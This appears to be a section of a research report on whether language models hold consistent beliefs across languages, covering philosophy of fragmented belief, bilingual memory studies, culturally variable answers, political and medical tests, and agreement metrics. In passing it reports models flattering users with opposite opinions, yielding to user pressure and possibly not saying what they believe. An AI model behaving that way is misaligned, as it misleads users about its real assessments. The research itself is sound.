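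Egan objects that representing Lewis with an impossible town instead would get his behavior wrong. Lewis navigates sensibly by one of two ordinary maps, not like someone who thinks Princeton defies geometry. The street and the railway both run east–west on one map and north–south on the other. They are parallel on both, so his belief that they are parallel is always active, while his beliefs about their direction are active at different times. In Lewis's words, the body of belief "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another". Egan adopts the philosopher Seth Yalcin's comparison of a person's beliefs to an atlas rather than a single map.

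We can write the whole atlas as a set of pairs,

{(*B*₁, *c*₁), (*B*₂, *c*₂), …}

where each *B* is a consistent body of information and each *c* specifies when it guides behavior. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo call a list of this kind an access table. The entries in *c* can't just be times or places. Robert Stalnaker, who with Lewis founded this approach, described a chess player who plays shrewdly but can't put his strategy into words. In Egan's version, the player gives sincere but terrible advice to his friends while playing an excellent game himself, so two bodies of information guide him at once, for different tasks.

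Access can also depend on the form of a question. Egan imagines a woman named Lucille who can't say what the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* was called, but agrees at once when someone suggests "Gretl". Both questions require the same information. Neither "she knows the name" nor "she doesn't know the name" would explain both of her responses.

For a language model, the language of the prompt could be one of the circumstances in the table. LLaMA2 correctly named Ottawa as Canada's capital in English but named Toronto in Chinese, so its table would have a different answer in each language's row. This description is compatible with either a single store of facts that the model accesses unevenly across languages or two separate stores, because fragmentation concerns which information guides which behavior and leaves open how a brain or network stores it.

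Elga and Rayo warn that if the circumstances in an access table are narrow enough, the table just lists everything the person would do and explains nothing. Egan regards this as an urgent problem for the approach. It is especially urgent for a model as sensitive to wording as GPT-3.5, because giving the model a separate body of beliefs for each wording would make it look like a coherent believer no matter what it answered.

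To avoid this, the answers within each row should be consistent with one another. Suppose a model's Chinese answers give Toronto as Canada's capital, place the parliament there, and state that a visitor to Ottawa would have to travel to see it. Then we have reason to speak of a Chinese map that is wrong about one thing. If the model instead places the parliament in Ottawa, Toronto was probably a slip, and there is no Chinese map. Matching single facts across languages, as most of the studies above do, can't distinguish these cases.

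### What language does to bilingual memory

Experiments show that language affects what people recall. In *Language-Dependent Recall of Autobiographical Memories* (2000), Viorica Marian and Ulric Neisser interviewed Russian–English bilinguals, using single words to prompt memories. The participants recalled more events from the Russian-speaking period of their lives when interviewed in Russian, and more from the English-speaking period when interviewed in English. A second experiment varied the languages of the interview and the prompt words separately, and both affected recall.

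Memories of one's own life may be more closely tied to a language than ordinary facts are. But Marian and Caitlin Fausey found a similar effect for new information in *Language-Dependent Memory in Bilingual Learning* (2006). Spanish–English bilinguals remembered material like that in school lessons better when they were tested in the language in which they had learned it. This is the closest human parallel to poor cross-lingual transfer in a model.

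Language also affects which general knowledge people recall. For *Language Context Guides Memory Content* (2007), Marian and Margarita Kaushanskaya asked Mandarin–English bilinguals questions with more than one good answer. For example, they asked participants to name a statue of someone standing with a raised arm and looking into the distance. Participants were more likely to name the Statue of Liberty when asked in English and a statue of Mao when asked in Mandarin.

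Even people's moral choices can vary with the language they are reading. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), by Albert Costa and colleagues, used a dilemma in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man off a footbridge to his death. In the larger of two experiments, 18% of participants who read the dilemma in their native language said they would push him, compared with 44% of those who read it in a foreign language. When saving the five required only pulling a switch, the figures were almost the same, at 81% and 80%. Costa and colleagues suggest that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing someone.

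These results support the modest claim that a person can understand two languages and still draw on different information in each. They don't show that bilinguals routinely contradict themselves. Liberty and Mao are both right answers, and someone can grow up in Moscow and later live in New York. Each participant in the footbridge experiment answered in only one language, so the result is a difference between groups. None of the four studies found fluent bilinguals who confidently named one capital of Canada in English and another in Mandarin, and probably few would.

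People's fragmentation also tends to be useful in a way that a model's may not be. Egan points out that someone driving in Baltimore doesn't need to recall everything they know about the streets of New Brunswick. Because attention is limited, it makes sense for their beliefs about Baltimore to be active there. GPT-3.5 showed a slight pattern of this sort when it did better on Dutch writers in Dutch. But a Chinese speaker is never better off being told that the capital of Canada is Toronto.

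### Knowing that the names match

Pierre's case is a poor analogy for most of these failures, because he never learned that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. A language model that correctly translates "Canada" into Chinese has, in some sense, the information that both names refer to the same country.

If a model did not know that its English and Chinese names for Canada were equivalent, all its answers could be true in one of Lewis's possible worlds, where the English name belongs to a country governed from Ottawa and the Chinese name to another country governed from Toronto. Once the model also accepts that the names belong to one country, no such world exists. Its answers then resemble Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton, which were inconsistent even though he knew what every word meant.

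Some models may be more like Pierre than this suggests, since several that Ai and colleagues tested made little use of a foreign name in an English sentence. But a model could still translate the name when asked to, just as the chess player can act on knowledge that he can't put into words. The link between the names would then be available for one task but not the other. Whether to call this ignorance or fragmentation depends partly on how widely the link is available, and Egan admits that there is no obvious way to measure that.

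### Repairing a contradiction

Lewis described his beliefs about Princeton in the past tense. A person who notices such a conflict normally tries to remove it by asking which belief has better evidence and giving up the other. Egan calls this defragmentation. People don't always manage it, and may keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless, or give up a belief but keep the conclusions they drew from it. Still, anyone who looked at a map of Princeton after noticing the problem would probably get the next journey right.

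Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), consider an argument from the philosopher Grace Helton that would rule out beliefs in a deployed language model. Helton argues that anyone who has a belief is obligated to change it in the face of strong contrary evidence. Since nobody is obligated to do something they can't do, she concludes that a state its owner can't revise is not a belief. A deployed model's weights stay fixed after training, so it might seem to have no beliefs.

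Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models can learn within a conversation. A model given two examples of a task often does better on the third, and it can respond to corrections. They distinguish between the lasting information in the weights and the temporary states that a prompt produces. Helton's argument might then be consistent with a model having beliefs during a conversation, even if nothing in its weights counts as a belief.

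Anyone who gives this reply concedes a lot about inconsistency across languages. If a user points out that a chatbot has named Ottawa as Canada's capital in English and Toronto in Chinese, the chatbot may well settle on Ottawa for the rest of the conversation. But the next person to ask in Chinese will still get Toronto, unless the product has saved a note of the correction. Even the correction within one conversation is hard to interpret, since the chatbot may just be agreeing with the user. The evidence of repair would be better if the chatbot then stopped recommending Toronto to a Chinese speaker who wanted to see the parliament.

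Developers can change a model's weights, but *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) treats this as an outside intervention rather than the model's own response to evidence. The editing experiments also show that such changes often fail to reach other languages. People also update only partially. Egan notes that if every new piece of information reached all of a person's fragments, the fragments would become more and more alike, and nobody would stay like Lucille for long. But people are better than models at noticing when their fragments disagree and reconciling them.

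### Does belief require coherence?

The main opposition to this tolerance of inconsistency comes from philosophers, most prominently Donald Davidson, who think that a creature with too little coherence has no beliefs at all. Davidson held that we can attribute a belief only as part of a large pattern of other beliefs, because the pattern helps determine what each one is about. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), he asked whether ancient people who supposedly thought the earth was flat were really thinking about the earth, if they believed none of what we believe about its place in the solar system.

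On Davidson's view, if a model's Thai answers about Canada's capital, provinces and neighbors were all wrong, the best conclusion might be that it has no beliefs about Canada when it operates in Thai, rather than many false ones. Nagasawa also draws on Davidson in discussing Pierre, to question whether we can infer a belief directly from someone's agreement with a sentence. The same caution applies to inferring a belief from one chatbot answer.

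But Davidson accepted that people can hold some contradictory beliefs. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), he explained irrational thinking by dividing the mind into partly independent structures, each largely rational on its own. His position is therefore closer to fragmentation than it first appears, because both allow conflict between the parts of a mind but require coherence within each part. A model could meet his coherence requirement if it were reliable and orderly in English and in Chinese but differed between them on a few facts, though not if its answers changed with every rewording.

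Goldstein and Levinstein place Davidson among the *interpretationists*, for whom having beliefs and desires just means behaving in complex ways that beliefs and desires explain best. They also quote a related definition from Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984), which says that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. A model that responds very differently to slight changes in a prompt is hard to describe in these terms. Goldstein and Levinstein call such instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that language models have minds.

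They offer two replies. The first is that each session with a model creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so sessions about chess and poetry need not agree. The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varied output, and that the model doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply might explain why a model flatters people with opposite opinions. It does little to explain a wrong answer about the capital of Canada, since it's unclear whom that answer would please. They also consider theories on which belief requires an internal representation with the right role in producing behavior. Instability is a problem on these theories too, because a representation that guides answers under one prompt but not the next may not have that role.

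### Whether a model ought to be consistent

A separate question is whether inconsistency is a fault in a language model at all. Hofweber and colleagues call something *irrational* if it falls short of the standards of rationality, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and *arational* if those standards don't apply to it, as with a toaster.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text is arational. A belief is defective if it is false, but an internal state of such a model is defective only if it makes the predictions worse. Because the training text contradicts itself, a model that reproduces the contradictions is doing what it was trained to do. They apply this even to a model that contains a world model. If a simplified and false picture of the world predicted the text better, it would not be a defect.

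Further training can change the standard. When developers reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states may acquire the purpose of being true, which would allow them to be beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so the model's beliefs ought to be consistent. Hofweber and colleagues think this applies to chatbots trained on human ratings, although they recognize that such ratings reward what people think is true.

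Anyone who excuses a model's contradictions because it only predicts text therefore gives up the claim that it has beliefs. Calling the model irrational for naming two capitals, however, assumes that it has beliefs. The contradiction counts against the quality of those beliefs, but not against the model's having them.

Even then, the cause of a particular contradiction may be unclear. A chatbot learns from inconsistent text and is also trained to be truthful, so its answers may conflict either because it followed the text faithfully or because it failed to be rational. Hofweber and colleagues suggest telling these causes apart by training models on text whose consistency researchers control. In related work, they did this with partly artificial data and found that a model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the data were.

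They also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a claim *p*. Ask it "Is it the case that *p*?", and let *as*(*p*) be the total probability of answers such as "yes", and *ds*(*p*) that of answers such as "no". The strength of belief, or credence, is

*cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*))

But the question has to be asked in some language. If the Thai version produces a different ratio, the formula gives the model two credences in the same claim, and someone has to choose one, average them or assign them to separate fragments.

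An argument that Hofweber and colleagues take from the philosopher James Joyce suggests that two credences are worse than one. It measures error by the squared distance between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Joyce proved that any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability has more error than some set that obeys them, whatever the facts turn out to be. The reasoning extends to languages. Let *a* and *b* be the model's credences in English and Thai, *m* their average, and *v* the truth value. Then

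(*v* − *a*)² + (*v* − *b*)² = 2(*v* − *m*)² + (*a* − *b*)²/2

If the model used *m* in both languages, the last term would disappear, so the total error would fall whether the claim was true or false. With credences of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, the total is 0.50 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. With 0.6 in both languages, the totals are 0.32 and 0.72.

But if the claim is true, the error in English rises from 0.01 to 0.16. This is one reason Egan doubts that it is always more rational to be unified. Someone with an unreliable way of forming beliefs may do better to keep those beliefs separate from the rest, so that their errors don't spread. A model that has learned a language from a small amount of poor text may be in that position, and merging everything would improve its English answers only if the other language added reliable information.

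### Whose beliefs are they?

Contradictory beliefs are a problem only if the same believer holds them. Disagreement between two people doesn't make either of them irrational. So it matters whether the believer is the trained network, a single conversation with it, or a character it plays. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, cite philosophers who separate these candidates, including David Chalmers, Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, and Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. The paper also offers a way to measure how far the candidates' beliefs agree.

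They first tested whether talk of belief helps to predict what models do. Nine models received 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient needs a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, a model responded to 16 prompts. Some asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision that depended on it. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all the responses to a case with a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's inferred degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they assumed that

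logit *P*(yes) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ logit(*z*)

where logit(*x*) = log(*x*/(1 − *x*)) and *β*ⱼ is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could use the *z* inferred from some responses to predict the others, putting cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second number for each case didn't improve the predictions. The weaker models were much less predictable. They also reacted to irrelevant differences in presentation, often needing a higher probability to act when the prompt called the action a bet than when it described an equivalent choice in other terms. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

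This is the best evidence so far, at least for the leading models, against the worry that models are too unstable to have beliefs. It tests coherence across tasks within a case, which is what both Davidson and the defenders of fragmentation need. However, Smolin and Wilder varied the kind of response and not the language. If they added translations of the prompts, a single *z* might predict the answers in every language, or each language might need its own. The second result would be a good reason to speak of fragments, since each *z* would still have to explain many different responses.

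To compare the network with individual conversations, they had two models reason about each case five separate times, then asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Estimates that followed different reasoning were still informative about each other, but usually less so than estimates that followed the same reasoning. So conversations with one network share many beliefs, but their beliefs can also differ even when the language is the same.

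Goldstein and Levinstein's first reply to instability is to treat a single conversation as the believer. On this view, most cross-lingual tests don't reveal contradictory beliefs, because the English and Chinese answers come from separate conversations. But this defends the consistency of the conversation, not of the network, which is usually what people mean when they ask whether "the model" understands. It also doesn't help when a user switches languages partway through a conversation and gets a different answer.

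The third candidate is a persona, such as the helpful assistant that a chatbot plays. An assistant with recognizably the same character in English and Chinese would be one persona, even if its beliefs differed between the two languages. If its character also changed with the language, there might be two personas, and their disagreement would be no more puzzling than one between two people. Smolin and Wilder's experiment does not test personas.

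Egan leaves open a similar question about people. Someone might be so fragmented that it would be wrong to speak of one person, as in a science-fiction story where one agent controls a body by day and another by night. If being a single believer depends on how much information the parts share and pass on to each other, then whether a network is one believer may depend on the languages. It is reasonable to treat Mistral as one believer in English and French, where many edits carried over, but much less so in Hebrew and Arabic, where almost none did.

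## The case that some answers should differ between languages

A model that answers a question differently in English and Japanese might be right both times. Even a good translation can change the question, because a word may cover different cases than its usual counterpart in the other language. People also treat the choice of language as a clue to where the speaker lives. The views discussed so far differ on what a model's inconsistent answers show, but they share the assumption that the answers really conflict, which can be wrong.

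### Knowing how to ski

The most detailed argument for this view is in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, by Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025). It builds on a survey in which Masaharu Mizumoto gave short stories to ordinary speakers of English and Japanese. In the Ski Case, someone who has never skied studies textbooks and videos about skiing. 19% of English speakers said this person knows how to ski, compared with 68% of Japanese speakers. In the Karaoke Case, someone becomes able to sing well by artificial means, without training. 79% of English speakers said this person has the know-how, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers.

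Mizumoto and colleagues cite linguistic work that offers an explanation. The English phrase is mostly about what a person can do, while the Japanese one is about how a thing ought to be done. The skier has learned the proper method but can't yet ski, and the singer can sing but never learned a method.

Mistranslation doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers tested the translation service DeepL and ChatGPT-4o on sentences about knowing how, both reliably translated the main Japanese constructions into the English one and vice versa. Culture is harder to rule out, because the English and Japanese speakers also differed in nationality. Mizumoto and colleagues reply that culture would have to produce two large effects in opposite directions, and that no known difference between Americans and Japanese would do so. Asking bilingual people the same question in both languages would be a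 more direct test.

If the explanation is right, a model with a unified world model should answer these questions differently. Let *s* be its single representation of the skier's situation. The two answers are then

*answer in English* = *K*ₑ(*s*), *answer in Japanese* = *K*ⱼ(*s*)

where *K*ₑ checks roughly whether the person can ski, and *K*ⱼ whether the person has learned how skiing should be done. The model has one picture of the world and two rules for describing it.

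### What the chatbots answered

In 2024, Mizumoto and colleagues gave four chatbots the stories and had each one translate them into Japanese. They asked each question in five new chats, and in five more if the answers varied. The table shows how often the answer was "yes".

| | Ski, English | Ski, Japanese | Karaoke, English | Karaoke, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 68% | 79% | 17% |
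| ChatGPT-4o | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Copilot | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Only Copilot's answers matched those of most speakers in every column, but on a similar story about swimming it answered "no" in Japanese, unlike most speakers. Gemini's answers about karaoke also differed between languages, but in the opposite direction from people's. So a difference between languages alone does not show that a model has detected a difference in meaning.

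ChatGPT and Claude were perfectly consistent on these two stories, but their answers don't match the majority view in either language. Most English speakers would say "yes" to the karaoke story, and most Japanese speakers would say "yes" to the skiing one. The chatbots may have been applying a stricter concept that requires both training and ability. On a different story, Claude justified a "no" by saying the person would need practice.

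Mizumoto and colleagues describe a conflict for developers between the goals of consistency across languages and "Folk-consistency", their term for fidelity to the way each language's speakers use their words. No model can achieve both in cases like these. Copilot and ChatGPT were both built on GPT-4o, so the researchers attribute the difference between them to the companies' later training, though they allow that it may be an unintended side effect of that training. They don't say which goal should take priority, but they object to the common assumption that more consistency is always better.

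### Questions that leave out the place

Concepts like "knowing how" may be fairly rare. A more common reason for answers to differ is that questions leave out context. Someone who asks in Italian for the emergency phone number probably doesn't want the American one.

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the place, such as the legal drinking age and the name of the first president. They wrote the questions in 12 languages, without naming a place, and collected the correct answers for 49 places. In languages other than English, about 50% of responses included the American answer, although it would be correct only about 26% of the time. Models often gave the American answer alongside the local one, but in 6.5% of responses they gave it instead of the local one. For example, a model answered a French question about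 "the constitution" with the date of the American one.

A model can be too consistent on these questions. A model that gave 911 as the emergency number in all 12 languages would get a perfect consistency score, but many of its answers would be wrong. Mor-Lan and colleagues also cite research in which training that improved transfer between languages erased some cultural knowledge.

However, language is a poor guide to place. French is an official language in 29 countries, and the answer 911 to a Spanish question is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain. A good answer would name the country it assumes or ask where the user is. Once the user has supplied that information, the reason for the answers to differ disappears. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) turns this into a rule. If *u* is a description of the user and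 *x* the content of the question, then a model *M* fails whenever

*M*(*u*, *x*, *l*₁) ≠ *M*(*u*, *x*, *l*₂)

for two languages *l*₁ and *l*₂, where the inequality means a difference in meaning and not just in wording. A user who has said that she lives in Peru should not get Spanish customs because she happened to write in Spanish.

The rule works well for emergency numbers but not for the Ski Case. The English and Japanese phrases mean different things regardless of any facts about the user, so the answers should differ even when one bilingual person asks in both languages.

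### Two stances on medical questions

The same problem arises in medicine, where the stakes are higher. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) find in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* that researchers have taken two stances, and those on each side rarely engage with the other's assumptions.

The consistency stance treats any difference between languages as an error. XLingHealth, for example, is a benchmark of medical questions and English reference answers translated into other languages. A model loses marks if its Hindi answer differs from the English one, on the grounds that wrong medical information can kill. This is sensible for a question about how a drug works in the body.

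The adaptation stance holds that a different answer in another language may be better. Researchers tested a chatbot that gives Indian women advice on sexual and reproductive health and found that an American-designed benchmark marked down suitable answers. It penalized dietary advice for not matching a list of fish sold in the United States, and breastfeeding advice for omitting American federal law. Guidelines also differ between rich countries. American doctors decide who needs osteoporosis treatment by combining bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while doctors in German-speaking countries use a calculator with about fifty more variables.

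Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States which stance they preferred. Of the language-technology researchers, 61% preferred consistency, as did 54% of the medical professionals and 19% of the anthropologists. Support among medical professionals was 65% in Germany and 43% in the United States. Respondents had to choose one stance for medicine as a whole, so we can't tell from the survey whether they would treat drug mechanisms and screening guidelines differently. Bui and colleagues found no study testing which approach leads to better patient outcomes.

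Most examples supporting adaptation concern where the patient is, not which language she speaks. A woman in Mumbai needs advice about fish sold in Mumbai even if she asks in English, and a Turkish speaker in Berlin needs the German osteoporosis guideline. These cases give good reason for a model to use information about the patient, but much less reason for it to change its answer because of the language alone.

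### Values and votes

Questions about values often have no agreed answer, which makes it harder to say when two answers conflict. A small test in 2026 asked two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6) to rate how good and important sensitive topics are for society, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models were asked for 20 ratings per topic in each of four languages. Prompts in Arabic generally lowered the ratings for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion and raised those for religion, while ratings for democracy, free speech and gender equality varied less. The standard deviation across languages averaged 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus, compared with 4.2 for each of the smaller models, but this difference could easily be due to chance. In Hindi, Sonnet refused all 20 times.

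The lower ratings in Arabic could be reasonable if the model interpreted the question as asking what people in Arabic-speaking countries think. But then it should give the same ratings in English when asked about those countries. If the question is about the model's own view, the rating shouldn't depend on the language. The shifts are also far from complete. An experiment by the journalist Kelsey Piper for The Argument found that chatbots tend to express liberal, secular values even in languages whose typical speakers don't share them.

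Sometimes answers in different languages differ only in manner. *Claude's values across models and languages* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages, adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most focused on rigor in English and Russian. These differences may reflect what counts as polite in each language, and Anthropic is unsure how much of the variation is desirable. But it warns that two people who submit the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different impressions of its quality. A warmer tone in Hindi is compatible with Claude having a single opinion of the plan, but a different estimate of the plan's chances is not.

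A Swiss study leaves less room for such excuses. Before each national vote, the Swiss government publishes a booklet in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 proposals from 2021 to 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. The country, the proposal and the official source were the same in every language. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused so often that Barmettler left it out of the main analysis. The others gave the same answer in all four languages on the following shares of votes:

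| Model | Same answer in every language (%) | Range of "yes" votes across languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9 | 46–48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8 | 46–50 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3 | 45–52 |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3 | 6–17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2 | 54–60 |
| Command A | 77.1 | 40–54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3 | 54–94 |
| Mistral Large | 50.0 | 17–82 |

Mistral voted for 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh. The Romansh figure is less reliable, because Mistral refused to answer 42% of the time in that language and Barmettler excluded refusals from the comparison. Llama's share of "yes" votes was 94% in Italian and 65% or less in the other languages.

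High consistency scores also need careful interpretation. Grok rejected almost everything, and a model that voted at random with Grok's rate of "yes" in each language would agree with itself across languages on about 61% of proposals. GPT-5.4's answers in German matched the actual vote result 97.9% of the time, so it may have memorized some results from its training data, which would make its answers consistent without any stable political judgment. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but could check this for only a few models and votes.

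If the less consistent models were picking up the views of each language community, their answers should differ most on proposals that divide German- and French-speaking Switzerland. Barmettler found no such pattern (a correlation of −0.23, not statistically significant), although 48 votes are too few to rule out a modest one. The inconsistency of Mistral and Llama more plausibly comes from a fault in how they process some languages than from sensitivity to Swiss politics.

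### How much is chance or translation?

Barmettler set the models' randomness to zero and used one answer per question, so the study doesn't directly measure chance variation. But when Barmettler gave the models longer versions of the booklet, including the arguments for and against, they kept the same answer on 81 to 96% of votes. Changing the language therefore affected Mistral's and Llama's answers much more than adding a lot of information did.

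*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) describes a study designed to separate these causes. The researchers gave five models the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French. This popular questionnaire uses 62 statements to place people on an economic and a social scale. Each model answered four times. On the economic scale, GPT-5.2 was 1.7 points further left in French than in English, while GPT-3.5 was 4.8 points further right. Every shift that persisted when the researchers varied the mix of statements was more than twice its typical variation between runs, so chance doesn't explain the largest shifts.

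Translation explains only part of these shifts. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used DeepL to retranslate the English statements into Spanish and French, and 55 of the 62 Spanish statements differed from the official versions. With the new translations, 12 of the 13 robust shifts kept their direction and remained robust. But some smaller shifts changed size or even direction, and rewording the statements or using a different questionnaire had similar effects. They conclude that such tests measure a model's politics only relative to a language and a questionnaire. They also cite a study of six models in five western European languages that found very few significant differences.

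With French prompts, GPT-3.5 moved right while GPT-5.2 and others moved left. If the prompts had made the models adopt French opinions, the models should have moved in the same direction.

Using professional translations doesn't stop models' answers from varying with language either. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, used 24 questions from a long-running European survey that human translators had put into eight languages. They tried every order of the five possible answers, along with small changes in format, which gave 5,760 prompts per question. In each of the seven most stable models, the language of the prompt predicted the answer better than the order did, after adjusting for the greater number of possible orders. The effect was concentrated in certain questions. In every language, the models rejected favoring men over women for jobs, but their answers about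 whether children must care for ailing parents, or whether people have a duty to have children, varied with the language. Labat and colleagues suggest that training against harmful statements may have unified the models' answers about job discrimination but not about family duties. They did not test paraphrases, so wording could account for some of the variation.

In other tests, translation may matter more. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that, on a stereotype test, a model made the same choice 65 to 74% of the time after items were reworded in the same language and 54 to 63% of the time after they were translated. Chance agreement would be 50 to 53%. The data can't show whether the model has different associations in each language or the translated items express something different.

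### One fact, one truth value

The argument that some answers should differ between languages does not apply to plain facts. Gold has atomic number 79 in every language, and LLaMA2 was wrong to answer in Chinese that Toronto is the capital of Canada. The argument therefore does not undermine most of the factual tests in the earlier sections.

But the reply doesn't refute the view that some answers should differ, because a sentence and its usual translation can state different facts, even if each fact has the same truth value in every language. If the Japanese sentence means that the skier has learned the proper method, it is true, and so is an English sentence that spells this out. If the English sentence means that the skier can ski, it is false, and stating the same thing in Japanese doesn't make it true. Likewise, "the emergency number in Spain is 112" is true in every language, but a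 question about the emergency number that leaves out "in Spain" can have different answers.

Mizumoto and colleagues go further and suggest that speakers of the two languages may really disagree about what knowing how is, with neither side at fault. A unified world model doesn't depend on settling that, because both sides can agree about what the skier has read and what will happen on the slope.

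### Asking in English about the Japanese answer

To tell a justified difference from an error, one can ask whether the model can account for its Japanese answer when it is working in English. The following test is this report's own proposal. If a single world model lies behind both answers, the information that justifies the Japanese answer should also be available in English. The test has four steps:

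1. Ask the question in both languages many times, with several paraphrases, to check that the answers reliably differ.
2. In a new conversation in English, show the model the story and the Japanese question. Ask what the right answer to the Japanese question is and why, without mentioning that its answers differ.
3. Use its explanation to predict the answers to new stories, and check the predictions against what it says in Japanese.
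4. Ask simpler questions about the original story in both languages, such as whether the person could ski down a hill today.

In the Ski Case, a unified model that follows each language's usage should explain in English that the Japanese phrase is about having learned the right method. To be consistent with that explanation, when asked about someone who has memorized every step of a backflip but can't do one, the model should say in Japanese that the person knows how to do a backflip, and in English that the person doesn't. Its answers to the simpler questions should be the same in both languages, because those questions are about the person's situation, not the meaning of "know how".

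The capital of Canada should produce a different result. If we asked LLaMA2 in English for the right answer to the Chinese question, it would presumably answer Ottawa. Its actual answer in Chinese would then conflict with its own account of what the question means, and we could call that answer an error. The same applies to Mistral's votes, unless it could identify something in the Romansh text of a proposal that justified a different vote. For the ratings in Arabic, the model might answer that it was describing local opinion. In that case, the difference should disappear when the question states whose opinion it is about.

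In the nearest precedent, Mizumoto and colleagues told chatbots that their answers differed between the two languages and asked for their "real answer". Copilot, which had followed speakers' usage most closely, admitted it had been inconsistent, then corrected itself in different ways in different chats. Gemini defended the difference three times, always in Japanese, but its reasons were muddled or irrelevant. Neither result is good evidence of a unified model that understands the two concepts. But the researchers' question implied that one answer was a mistake, and chatbots often give in to that kind of pressure, so the second step asks about the Japanese question without mentioning a conflict.

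A model could pass part of the test by repeating something it has read about Japanese, so the new stories in the third step matter more than the explanation. It could also translate the English story into Japanese, answer in Japanese and report the result. That would show it can reconcile its answers, but not that it uses one internal representation for both languages.

Failure to explain how the two phrases differ would be weaker evidence, because a model might still use each one correctly. Mizumoto's results surprised Japanese philosophers, even though they use their own language perfectly well. Stalnaker's chess player similarly can't put a winning strategy into words.

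## What an agreement score measures, and tests that measure more

Gold has the same atomic number in every language, so a model's answers to factual questions like this should match across languages. But the share that match depends heavily on how many questions the model gets right and on how much the questions vary in difficulty. Two unconnected stores of facts can easily get a high score, so agreement alone can't serve as a benchmark for a unified world model. Some ways of counting agreement are more informative than others, though, and some newer tests check more than whether answers match.

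### Three ways to count agreement

The simplest metric is raw answer agreement, the share of questions on which a model's answers in two languages mean the same thing. Ohmer and colleagues use a score of this kind, although their model translated the questions itself. Raw agreement counts a shared wrong answer the same as a shared right one.

Another metric, the overlap of correct answers, ignores shared mistakes. If *K*(*a*) is the set of questions that the model gets right in language *a*,

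*O*(*a*, *b*) = |*K*(*a*) ∩ *K*(*b*)| / |*K*(*a*) ∪ *K*(*b*)|

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) report in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* that an early study of Multilingual BERT used this metric and found that the highest overlap was 34%, between English and Dutch. They proposed RankC (ranking-based consistency) to count shared mistakes as well and to use more of the model's output than its first choice.

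For RankC, each question comes with a list of *N* candidate answers, about ten on average, translated into every language. The model's probabilities put the candidates in order. Let *P*@*j* be the share of the top *j* candidates in one language that are also among the top *j* in the other. The consistency of one question is a weighted average of these shares,

Σⱼ *w*ⱼ · *P*@*j*, where *w*ⱼ = *e*^(*N*−*j*) / Σₖ *e*^(*N*−*k*)

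and RankC is the mean over all questions. The weights fall quickly, so the top of each list matters most.

Qi and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the original language of *The Godfather* and three candidate answers. Suppose the model ranks them Italian, English, Russian when asked in English, and Italian, Russian, English when asked in Spanish. The first choices match, so *P*@1 is 1. Only one of the top two matches, so *P*@2 is 1/2, and *P*@3 is 1 because both lists contain the same three languages. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the score is 0.88. The correct answer is English, so the score is high even though the model's first choice is wrong in both languages.

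With ten candidates, first place carries 63% of the weight. A model whose first choices always matched would therefore score at least 63%, which Qi and colleagues suggest as the threshold for high consistency. Two random orderings would score about 16% on average. Most of the models they tested scored closer to 16% than to 63%. BLOOM-3b averaged 25% over 17 languages, and XLM-R and mT5 averaged 32%.

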